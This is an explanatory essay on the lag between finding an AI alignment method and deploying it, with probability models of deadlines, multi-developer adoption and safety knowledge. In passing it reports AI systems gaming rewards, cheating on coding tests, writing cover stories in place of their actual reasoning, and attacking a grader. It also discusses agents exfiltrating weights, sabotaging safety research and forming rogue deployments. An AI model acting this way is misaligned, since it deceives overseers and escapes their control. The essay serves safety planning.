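# The lag between solving AI alignment and deploying the solution in frontier AI systems

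## From a discovered solution to a safe system

The implementation lag in AI alignment is the time between discovering a method that would make a very capable AI system safe and having that method work in the systems that need it. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems largely by trial and error, rewarding outputs that score well on some test, and a system can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more capable models are better at gaming their rewards, to the point of bypassing safety guardrails when cheating earns a higher score.

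A misaligned system of modest ability does limited harm, but at some level of capability, called the capability threshold, it could cause an irreversible catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave an idea of how AI systems might approach this threshold. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that the possible damage would keep growing from there. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, and it can move. If computer networks were better defended, for instance, a system would need more skill to do lasting harm.

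Only a few companies are close enough for the question to arise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A developer's follower gap is the number of months by which its capabilities trail the leader's.

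Simple models of AI risk reduce all this to two dates. The discovery date (A) is when someone first has a method that would align systems at the threshold, and the threshold date (C) is when a developer's system first crosses it. In a deadline model, the outcome is safe if A comes before C. Amodei's case for slowing down uses similar reasoning. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining, the first long phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, in an attempt to push C back.

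A deadline model compares the date a method is discovered with the date a system crosses the threshold, which leaves out the time needed to put the method into use. Suppose researchers find a method in January 2030 and a system crosses the threshold in January 2031. Under a deadline model, this is a success with a year to spare. But if the method takes sixteen months to reach the systems that need it, it arrives four months late. The effective deadline for discovery is therefore C minus L, where C is the date the system crosses the threshold and L is the implementation lag. Slack is the time left before C after the method has been implemented, which in this example is negative four months.

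### One method, four stages

A team might publish a training procedure that gets language models to report their aims truthfully, so that developers can correct the bad ones. If the procedure would work at the threshold, the discovery date has passed, but nobody knows it, because the team has results on small models and other teams have equally good results for procedures that will fail.

Validation means telling these apart. Other groups repeat the experiment, try the procedure on larger models and attack it, for example by training a model to hide an aim and checking whether the procedure reveals that aim. This gets harder as models improve. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will be able to "trick us successfully", and other sources described internal models that wrote cover stories instead of their actual reasoning. This is awkward for the imagined procedure because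 a deceptive model would also produce a reassuring report of its aims.

Engineering makes the procedure part of production training. The team's code ran on a few small models, but a developer has to run it across a large cluster of chips, alongside every other training step, and make sure that later rounds of trial-and-error training do not undo its effects. The procedure may require more computing power, delay the product or make its answers worse. This extra computing, delay or loss of performance, compared with building an unaligned system, is called the alignment tax. If the procedure has to act from the start of training and a large run is already under way, the developer must either restart the run or wait for the next model.

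The next stage is adoption by other leading developers, and the adoption lag is the time between the first developer's use of the method and theirs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is optimistic about this stage. He describes Anthropic's founding strategy, in which other companies could adopt safety techniques once Anthropic had published them. He also says that new recruits tell the companies they turned down that some responsible practice decided their choice, and that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own firm's influence, and a rival can be interested in a practice for a long time before it accepts the alignment tax.

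Regulatory uptake is the stage at which a government requires the method or the result it achieves. This matters most for developers who would not otherwise adopt the method. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

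These stages can overlap. Some validation has to come first, because a developer needs a reason to choose this procedure over the alternatives. Engineers can then start work while outside groups are still testing. The last part of validation has to wait for the engineers, because it must test the production system rather than the prototype. A competing developer can begin its own engineering on the day the paper appears, provided the paper contains enough detail. If the first developer keeps the details secret, the competitor has to wait for them or rediscover them.

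Rules are the most flexible in their timing. Legislators have to wait for evidence that a particular procedure works before requiring it, but a law that requires developers to demonstrate safety and lets them choose how could be in force before anyone has found a method. The five elements that Amodei proposes for American legislation are closer to this second kind: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving AI, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Passing such a law early would remove most of the legislative delay, though regulators would still have to decide whether a new method satisfied it.

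Every developer has to do the engineering, but some of the other stages may turn out to be unnecessary. If every relevant developer adopts the method willingly, nobody has to wait for legislation. If only one developer ever comes near the threshold, or if the first to get there can stop the others from doing harm, wider adoption matters much less. Even validation isn't strictly necessary, because an untested method that works protects people just as well as a tested one, but a developer who skips the tests risks relying on a method that doesn't work.

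### A calculation from 2021

*Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, a 2021 post by JJ Hepburn on the online forum LessWrong, builds a planning exercise around the gap between finding a solution and using it. The exercise starts from a median date of 2051 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution. A plan that finishes at the median has an even chance of finishing too late, so Hepburn set the due date at 2036, the year by which he put the probability of transformative AI at 10 percent.

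The solution has to be in use by 2036. Hepburn allowed five years to get there from a "whiteboard solution", an idea that someone has only just sketched, which moved the due date for the idea to 2031. He then halved the remaining time to allow for the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take. He counted that as another five years and arrived at 2026. The three due dates were about 170, 104 and 52 months from the time of writing. The rounding is loose (half of 104 months is a little over four years), but Hepburn said he had chosen the numbers for ease of demonstration.

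Of the 25 years between 2026 and 2051, fifteen come from caution about when the AI will arrive, five from the expectation that research will overrun, and only five from implementation lag. Hepburn offered no evidence for the implementation figure. The exercise does show that a lag reduces the time available for research by the same amount, even for someone who thinks the danger is decades away. It also separates discovery work, which looks for a method of alignment or improves the understanding behind one, from implementation work, which shortens the lag. Implementation work includes testing methods, production engineering, tools, transfer to other developers, standards and rules.

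A reader of the post objected that nobody in 2026 would trust a method meant for the systems of 2050, because nobody knows how machine learning will behave at that scale. The reader thought researchers should work out the theory early and adapt it as models grow. Hepburn replied that 2050 was only the median, that the AI might come much sooner, and that "having a theory isn't enough". The reply is fair but incomplete, because the subtraction doesn't account for when testing becomes possible. The same reader wanted to try any solution on an AI about as intelligent as a dog before relying on it. If convincing tests need models fairly close to the threshold, part of the lag can't begin until those models exist, even if the method is found ten years early.

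### Why the clock stops inside the company

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains why safety testing just before public release is not enough for AI. That timing suits products such as cars and toys because their main risk falls on the customer. But a misaligned AI agent used inside a company could sabotage further AI research, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside computers, or persuade and coerce people into helping it, and some of this could happen during training. Tests just before release would come too late to prevent these harms, though METR still considers them necessary to guard against malicious customers.

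The most capable systems are also the most likely to be used first inside the company that developed them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their best systems this way because AI researchers are their scarcest labour, and a company that automates that labour pulls further ahead. Some systems may never be released, so a lag measured to public release would have no end point for them.

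Automating research with AI poses a risk to the four stages. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned model could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successors. A developer that automates its research might therefore be relying on a misaligned system to validate and build the method meant to correct it.

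Charnock and colleagues also reject the usual definition of an internally deployed model. They count any model that performs privileged tasks inside a developer, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. Their definition suits this question better because a model with access to the training pipeline can still cause harm after the company starts selling it. Regulators have begun to address internal use as well. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how a model is used to develop other models. Neither specifies which details a developer must disclose.

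In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills, and an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models were also behind that year's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their performance. The incident shows that harm can start before release, but nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so it doesn't show how large the harm could get.

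METR examined whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security measures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

Crossing the threshold raises the hazard, the chance per month that catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet, but does not make catastrophe certain. A developer might notice in time and shut the system down or keep it under close watch. The real cut-off can also fall before the threshold date. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that planners should care about the point of no return, the day on which people lose the ability to reduce the risk much. In one of his examples,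 it is already too late before anyone has released a superhuman system. The system is "still in its box", but nobody knows how to align it, and other groups will build their own too soon to be convinced of the danger. He adds that people might lose their influence over years rather than in a day. The threshold date is therefore a simplification, but it is much closer to the moment that matters than the date of a product launch.

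### What the evidence has to settle

Hepburn's five years was a single guess at the whole time from discovered solution to working system. Replacing that guess requires knowing how long validation, engineering, adoption and regulatory uptake each take, and past techniques, company practice and legislative records offer some evidence on all four. The lag depends on whether these stages overlap. It will be long if each stage waits for the one before, and much shorter if developers and legislators work in parallel. It also depends on whose adoption matters. If only the first developer to cross the threshold can cause a catastrophe, the lag ends when the method works in that developer's systems. If a rival a few months behind is just as dangerous, the lag runs until the rival has the method too, and the follower gap is the only extra time available for that.

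## How a lag moves the deadline: the basic mathematics

A deadline model depends on a single probability, P(A ≤ C), the chance that someone discovers a method of alignment before a system crosses the capability threshold. Apart Research (2022) tried to calculate something close to it in *Safety timelines*. At a meeting in London, fourteen people marked on a whiteboard when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and then tried to do the same for a solution to alignment. Very few of them had thought about when alignment would be solved, and those who gave a date ended up at 2037.

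Apart Research represented the date of an alignment solution with a bell curve centered on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years. It compared random dates from this curve with random dates from Metaculus forecasts of an early form of AGI, and the solution came first 58.73 percent of the time. Apart Research offered the curve only as an illustration, and it is rough: it puts about a 7 percent chance on a solution before 2022, when the post appeared. The calculation also leaves no time for deployment, since it counts a solution as in time even if it arrives the day before AGI.

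If implementation takes time L, a solution found at time A is deployed at A + L, and the probability that it is deployed in time is P(A + L ≤ C). Subtracting L from both sides gives A ≤ C − L, so the effective deadline for finding the solution is C − L. Shortening the lag by a month therefore raises the probability by the same amount as delaying the threshold by a month, though one may be far harder than the other. Cryptographers use a similar formula, Mosca's inequality, to decide how soon to replace codes that a quantum computer could break.

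In Apart Research's calculation, a lag of L years makes every date on the bell curve for solving alignment L years later. The curve is so wide that no single year holds more than about 4 percent of it. Each year of lag therefore lowers the chance of deploying the solution before AGI by at most about 4 percentage points, whatever the AGI forecast, and a three-year lag would leave that chance at 47 percent or higher. Each year of lag can lower it by much more when the dates are less spread out.

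A late method does not make catastrophe certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a related condition, in which consequential changes in AI capability reach deployment faster than people can assess them and respond. The paper cautions that this mismatch doesn't prove the existing safeguards inadequate, because they may already cover the new behaviour or the developer may hold the system back. The risk added by a delay depends on the hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, gives the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the period. At 1 percent a month, a year of exposure gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. A method that arrives four months late would add a risk of about 4 percent. The examples below treat every late method as a failure, which makes them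 somewhat pessimistic.

### An example with two uncertain dates

The worked examples here use made-up inputs and are not forecasts. Suppose that discovery takes eight years on average and the threshold is five years away on average. Suppose also that the two waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed. This means that if an event hasn't happened yet, its chance of happening in the next month is the same however long people have already waited. The rate of an exponential distribution is one divided by its mean, so discovery has a rate of a = 0.125 per year and the threshold has a rate of c = 0.2 per year.

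Without a lag, the chance that discovery comes first is its share of the combined rate, a/(a + c) = 0.125/0.325, or 38 percent.

With a lag, no system may cross the threshold for another L years after the discovery. Since the chance of crossing is the same every month, the probability of getting through those L years is e^(−cL), whether the discovery came early or late. This gives

P(A + L ≤ C) = a/(a + c) × e^(−cL).

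With a lag of 1.5 years, the second factor is 0.74, and the chance of success falls from 38 to 28 percent. With a lag of three years, the factor is 0.55 and the chance is 21 percent. The three-year lag removes almost half the chance of success, even though it is much shorter than the average wait for discovery. The second factor depends only on the ratio of the lag to the average time to the threshold, so the discovery rate a doesn't affect it.

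A lag of a given length lowers the chance of success more if AI speeds up research. Suppose AI halves both average times, to four years for discovery and two and a half for the threshold. The chance that discovery comes first is still 38 percent. But if the lag remains 1.5 years, the chance of success is 21 percent, the same as for a three-year lag at the original speed. Some parts of the lag, such as passing a law, may take just as long even when research speeds up.

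A commenter on *Safety timelines* doubted that the two dates could be independent. AI tools that bring the threshold closer may also help people find a method, and progress on alignment can make AI more capable. Treating the dates as independent misses the scenarios in which both come early, where a fixed lag is most harmful.

### Does the shape of the forecast matter?

The five-year average is at least in the range of some current forecasts. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, covers the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. One of the three forecasters put the chance of having one at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. An exponentially distributed arrival time with a mean of five years gives 49 and 81 percent by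 those dates. But the forecast assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible, and an automated coder could be well short of the threshold.

Real forecasts also differ in shape from an exponential. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) discusses Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, with about a 10 percent chance of arrival within a year and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 25 years. The exponential with a five-year mean has a similar median, but it gives an 18 percent chance of arrival in the first year and less than a 1 percent chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord's own forecast, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned, is wider than Kokotajlo's, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years.

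Other forecasters have proposed distributions that could replace the exponential. *Views on when AGI comes* suggests starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe the wait for several exponential steps in a row. An older framework from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used beta-geometric distributions, which describe repeated attempts when nobody knows the chance of success per attempt. The table applies the same lags to a simple version of each. In the two-step version, reaching the threshold requires two successive advances, which take an average of 2.5 years each. In the unknown-rate version, the average wait is equally likely to be two years or eight. The overall mean wait is five years in every row.

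| Threshold date | No lag | 1.5-year lag | 3-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38% | 28% | 21% |
| Two steps | 42% | 31% | 21% |
| Unknown rate | 35% | 25% | 19% |

The starting chances differ, but in all three cases a lag of 1.5 years removes about a quarter of the chance of success and a lag of three years removes roughly half. The exponential is a poor forecast, but it gives a reasonable estimate of the share lost, at least when the average wait is five years. With Ord's longer forecast, the same lags would remove a much smaller share.

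The choice of planning date matters more. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the deadline for alignment should be the date by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, rather than the median date. Hepburn's exercise also used the 10 percent date. In the exponential example, the median threshold date is three and a half years away, so with a lag of 1.5 years the effective deadline is two years from now. The 10 percent date is about six months away, so its effective deadline passed a year ago. Someone who wants 90 percent confidence in that situation has to delay the threshold or shorten the lag, because faster discovery work can't meet a deadline that has already passed.

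### When nobody knows the lag

If the lag is uncertain rather than fixed, but independent of both dates, the success factor is the average of e^(−cL) over the possible lags. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5 years. The mean is still 1.5 years, but the factor rises from 0.74 to 0.76, and the chance of success from 28.5 to 29.1 percent. If the lag is exponentially distributed with the same mean, the factor is 1/(1 + 0.2 × 1.5), or 0.77, and the chance of success is almost 30 percent.

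The spread in lags helps because e^(−cL) falls steeply at first and then flattens. Cutting the lag from 1.5 years to 0.5 adds 0.16 to the factor, while extending it to 2.5 years subtracts only 0.13. Extra delay does less harm when the lag is already long because many of the cases it could affect are already lost.

Uncertainty about the lag helps when the average lag would be too long to meet the threshold, and hurts when it would be short enough. Suppose the threshold is known to fall exactly two years after the discovery. A fixed lag of 1.5 years then always succeeds, while a lag that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5 years succeeds only half the time. If the threshold is instead one year after the discovery, the fixed lag always fails and the uncertain one still succeeds half the time.

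In general, a small spread in the lag helps if the time between discovery and threshold is less likely to be slightly longer than the average lag than slightly shorter, which is always true when C is exponential. The spread hurts if the slightly longer time is more likely. This could easily happen with a peaked forecast like Kokotajlo's, if someone found a method a couple of years before the peak and the average lag were one year.

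An uncertain lag usually consists of several uncertain stages. If the stages follow one another and their lengths are independent, their success factors multiply. Suppose the lengths of validation, engineering and adoption are each exponentially distributed with a mean of six months. Each stage then has a factor of 1/(1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.91, so it removes only 9 percent of the remaining chance and doesn't look like much of a problem by itself. Together the three stages have a factor of 0.75, which lowers the chance of success to 29 percent.

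Stages can add up to much more than eighteen months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, medical AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. In the example, a three-year lag would leave a 21 percent chance, and a five-year lag 14 percent. AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Both figures describe adoption across whole professions, though, and an alignment method might need to reach only a handful of companies.

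The multiplication also assumes that validation time and engineering time are independent. But a complicated method is probably hard both to test and to build. This correlation makes very short and very long total lags more common, which has the same small effect as any other spread in the lag. Here it would raise the factor from 0.75 to at most 0.77.

### Waiting for the last developer

If several developers could cause a catastrophe, the method has to reach all of them. Suppose five developers start work on it on the same day, and each independently takes an exponential time with a mean of six months. The first to finish needs only 6/5 months on average, because any of the five could be first. The next one takes another 6/4 months, then 6/3, then 6/2, and the last developer takes a further six months on its own. The total is almost 14 months. For n developers with a mean of m, the average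 time until the last one finishes is

m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

The success factor falls from 0.91 with one developer to 0.80 with five, which lowers the overall chance of success from 35 to 31 percent, even though no developer is slower on average than any other. Each further developer adds less delay than the one before. Ten developers would need about 17.6 months, only four months more than five developers would.

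The formula assumes that every developer eventually adopts the method. If one refuses, the chance of success is zero, however quickly the other four finish. Delays may also have a common cause, such as a paper that leaves out important details. In that case, the last developer tends to finish closer to the average.

A more serious problem is that the calculation holds every developer to the leader's deadline. A developer that is eight months behind crosses the threshold later, so it can adopt the method later without causing harm. The correct condition is

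A + L_i ≤ C_i for every developer i,

where L_i is the time developer i needs and C_i is the date on which its own system crosses the threshold. If the follower gap stays constant, C_i is the leader's threshold date plus the gap. Each developer's lag then counts only to the extent that it exceeds its gap.

For example, suppose the leader needs six months to adopt a method, one follower is four months behind and needs ten, and another is eight months behind and needs twenty. The first follower's gap offsets the extra four months it needs, so it adds nothing to the leader's six. The second follower's gap offsets only eight of its twenty months, so the lag for the whole group is twelve months. It would be twenty if everyone had to meet the leader's deadline, or six if only the leader mattered.

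The same correction improves the outcome in the five-developer example. If the followers trail the leader by two, four, six and eight months and nothing else changes, the group's average lag falls from 13.7 to 10.5 months and the success factor rises from 0.80 to about 0.845. This recovers about two fifths of what was lost by going from one developer to five.

Estimates of how far followers trail the leader vary. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* found that Chinese models trailed by about four months on one index that combines many benchmarks, but said the true gap was probably larger. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and Amodei put China's lag at rarely more than six to twelve months. Gaps of this size would give enough time to a follower that takes half a year longer than the leader to adopt a method,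 but not to one that takes two years longer.

The gap can also change, especially if the leader slows down to implement the method. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is a small example. Suppose, generously, that it delays the company's threshold date by the full six weeks. In the one-developer example with a lag of 1.5 years, the chance of success would rise from 28.5 to 29.2 percent. But other developers' threshold dates would stay the same, so those developers would get six weeks closer to Anthropic.

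According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country paused frontier development, a rival would catch up in about a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown. He points out that the American lead over China is much shorter than that and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. His argument is mostly about the time needed to find a reliable method, so if he is right, implementing that method would take additional time.

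### When the stages overlap or have to wait

Adding up the stages overstates the lag if some can run at the same time. Suppose validation and engineering each take an exponential time with a mean of six months. If they run one after the other, they take a year on average and the success factor is 0.83. If both started on the day of the discovery, the average would be nine months and the factor 0.87. Full overlap is unlikely because each stage partly depends on the other. *A note about differential technological development* makes a similar point about alignment research, and one reader summed up that point as "not parallelizable". Validation is partly research, so extra people may not speed it up much either.

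Work finished before the discovery, such as passing a general law, doesn't count towards L. Other work may have to wait for more advanced models. Suppose convincing tests require models close to the threshold, and such models appear only nine months before a system crosses it. If the tests take six months and the engineering that follows takes another six, the method is three months late. In this case A + L ≤ C isn't enough, because the tests and everything after them also have to fit between the arrival of suitable models and the threshold. Faster testing can fix this, as can a pause once the suitable models exist, but earlier discovery can't.

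### When the lag depends on the time left

The formulas so far assume that the lag does not depend on how close the threshold is. But developers might hurry when they see danger approaching, or they might work badly under pressure, so that a late discovery takes longer to implement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that in a race, faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and competition pulls people and AI labour away from safety.

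Suppose the lag is three years when the threshold is more than four years away at the time of discovery, and one year when it is closer. Every discovery with at least one year left then succeeds, and the overall chance of success is 31 percent. If the lag is instead one year when the threshold is more than four years away and three years when it is closer, a discovery with two years left fails, and the overall chance drops to 21 percent. The average lag is about two years in both cases. The outcome depends on the lag for methods discovered with barely enough time left, so evidence from calm periods could mislead in either direction.

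Developers can hurry only if they know that the threshold is close. In the exponential model they never know this, because the expected wait is always five more years. Real developers have more evidence, including tests of their own models. But Ord thinks the uncertainty about timing is unlikely to go away until the events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses are still possible.

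The easiest way to hurry is to skip tests. Suppose this cuts the lag from eighteen months to six, which raises the success factor in the exponential example from 0.74 to 0.90. If developers would have a 90 percent chance of choosing a method that works with the tests, skipping them improves the overall odds of success as long as that chance is still above about 74 percent without them. Below that, the extra year of testing is worth the delay, even though the threshold might arrive in the meantime.

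## Models in which safety builds up gradually

The calculations so far assume that someone discovers a method on a particular date. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has questioned whether "solving the alignment problem" is a clear description of the goal. He compared it to asking whether engineers would solve the "rocket alignment problem" before launching the first rocket to the Moon, when the question that interested him was whether the rocket would get there. He was also unsure whether success means aligning the first AGI. He thought it might instead be a matter of degree, such as the share of AI-controlled resources that ends up serving human purposes.

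If he is right, there is no discovery date A from which to measure a lag. But each safety improvement still has its own lag, which is the time between learning something useful and having it work in the systems that need it.

### Catching and fixing misalignment

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that a definitive solution to alignment could easily take many years and that developers can't count on being able to wait that long. It proposes that they instead set up about half a dozen largely independent ways to detect misalignment, such as inspecting a model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring the model after release.

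When a check finds a problem, the developer looks for the cause, perhaps a badly designed reward or a batch of mislabelled data. It then rewinds fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and tries again with a change, repeating this until no warning signs remain. In one small example, Anthropic noticed partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and adjusted the fine-tuning. This reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the company still judged the model worth releasing.

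The lag in this plan is the length of a cycle multiplied by the number of cycles. If a cycle takes six weeks and each attempt has a one-in-three chance of passing the checks, the developer needs three attempts on average, or about four months. A cycle could be slow and expensive because it may mean throwing away much of a training run. A slow cycle is worse after release, because the developer must either withdraw the faulty model or keep using it while the next one trains.

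Repeating the cycle also weakens the checks, because a model that finally passes may have become better at evading them instead of better aligned. Anthropic thinks a developer with an excellent set of checks could plausibly run thousands of cycles safely, but that a handful of cycles might be too many for a developer with only two or three checks.

A pass that comes after many failed attempts deserves less trust, even if the checks remain just as reliable, because the failures suggest that aligned models are rare. Suppose the checks catch 99 percent of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, the chance is about 50 percent.

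The plan is meant for AI at roughly the level of human experts. According to the essay, existing methods will probably become less reliable at detecting and fixing misalignment in systems that reason far better than people. The hope is that AI systems that do research at the human level, once aligned, will do much of the safety work for their successors. Their results would also need time to reach the models being trained.

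### Safety as a stock of knowledge

In Gan's economic model of slowing AI development, safety improves month by month and no single advance counts as the solution. The model covers the period between an automated coder and an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It includes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from operating an AI model of a given capability, so it accumulates for as long as that model is in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, so it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing down prolongs the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so the delay is worthwhile mainly if people use the extra time to make the models safer.

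Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which scales down both kinds of hazard:

hazard per month = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Adding 0.69 to S halves the total.

The main inputs come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals for controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Hazard rises so steeply that three quarters of it falls in the last three months. The lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, which adds 0.086 to S each month and so removes about 8 percent of all later hazard. Using all of it for safety could add 0.236 a month, which is less than three times the progress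 for twenty times the computing power, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

Gan asks whether a regulator could cap the hazard at about 0.05 a month without letting a rival overtake the lab. Before any safety knowledge, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is about 57 times the cap. At that rate, catastrophe would arrive within eleven days on average. To meet the cap, S must reach at least ln 57, or 4.05, which takes at least 17.2 months of all-out safety research at 0.236 a month. The lab has a year before a rival would catch up, so it can take 18 + 12 = 30 months in total. It can meet the cap in that time only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the scenario assumes.

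That figure is a bare minimum, because a lab that devoted everything to safety would never build the final model. Under a plan that includes building it, the lab works only on safety for a year and then follows its original development schedule a year late. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, so by then an eighth of it is enough to keep to the schedule, and the rest can still go to safety. Customers would get no service for 30 months. The plan requires 0.69 of the assumed productivity, and at that level it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

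### Adding a lag

In Gan's equations, safety knowledge lowers the hazard as soon as it is gained. Gan also repeats the calculation with safety research that is more or less productive, and with half of the knowledge becoming useless as models improve. None of these versions adds a delay between gaining knowledge and being protected by it.

Adding a lag means replacing S(t) with S(t − L), so that a model's protection comes only from research finished at least L months earlier. Gan did not calculate the figures that follow, which extend the scenario. Research from the last L months arrives too late to protect the final model, so only 30 − L of the 30 months count. The minimum productivity becomes

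17.2/(30 − L).

The table gives this minimum and the productivity required by the plan that starts with a year of safety research. A value of 1 is the productivity the scenario assumes.

| Implementation lag | Minimum for any plan | A year of safety first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 12 months | 0.96 | 1.14 |

With a lag of 12 months, the safety-first plan would exceed the cap even if research were as productive as assumed, and with a lag of more than about 13 months, every plan would. Each month of lag worsens the minimum as much as losing a month of lead over the rival, so a six-month lag uses up half of the year that the lab can spare. The lag essentially replaces the single effective deadline of the earlier calculations with a deadline for each piece of research.

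The lag also raises the hazard in the meantime. At the ordinary pace of 0.086 a month, a six-month lag leaves S lower by 0.52, which makes the hazard on a given date about 1.7 times as high. Over the whole period at full speed, this would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 90 percent. The same lag raises the hazard more when research is progressing faster. With all computing power on safety, it would multiply the hazard by about four.

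The rise to 90 percent assumes that the original 75 percent left out the lag. But the 75 percent is a judgment about the real world, where findings take time to use, so it may already include a lag. If that lag is six months, eliminating it would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 57 percent. Either way, the lag changes the chance of catastrophe by at least 15 percentage points, even with no failure of research.

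Differences in lag between improvements matter less when safety builds up gradually than in a deadline model. If knowledge grows steadily and each improvement has its own lag, the early arrivals make up for the late ones, and only the average lag affects the hazard. In a deadline model, the outcome depends on one method, which may have an unusually long lag.

A lag also changes what a pause achieves. Suppose the lag is six months and the lab stops capability research for six months while its safety research continues at the usual pace. The hazard of its current model falls by about 40 percent during the pause, but all of the reduction comes from research done before the pause. If the lab also moves its idle computing power to safety research, the additional findings come into use only after capability research restarts. If the pause begins three months before the end of the 18-month schedule,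 only half of those findings will be in use before the final model arrives.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same stock of knowledge, again without a lag, to ask whether computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. When it comes from customers, spending more of it early in the period works better, because early knowledge protects more of the period. At the paper's baseline budget, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. With a lag, research at the end of the period would protect nothing, so the advantage of starting early should be larger.

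If the lag is longer than the whole period, none of the new research comes into use. The result is the same as in Gan's case where safety research is useless. In that case, a permanent limit on computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model and the extra time doesn't improve safety.

### Pausing with the real system

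Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how long people alive today should want to wait before someone launches an AI far more capable than they are. Waiting makes the launch safer, but in the meantime people keep dying of causes that such an AI might cure. In the simplest version, the risk of catastrophe at launch starts at p and falls at a steady rate r, and the wait that maximises life expectancy is

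t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Bostrom sets the annual death rate at 1 in 40 before a successful launch (m₀) and 1 in 1,400 after it (m₁). If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, and the risk at launch is about 3 percent. The best wait would be shorter if progress were much faster, because the risk would soon be low, or if progress were very slow, because waiting would barely reduce the risk.

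An implementation lag can lengthen the best wait before launch or make it better not to wait at all. If every improvement takes a year to come into use, the best wait in the 50 percent example grows by exactly a year. If the risk instead starts at 5 percent and again halves every year, the best wait without a lag is about seven months. With a one-year lag, the first twelve months of waiting bring no improvement, and launching immediately gives a higher life expectancy than waiting.

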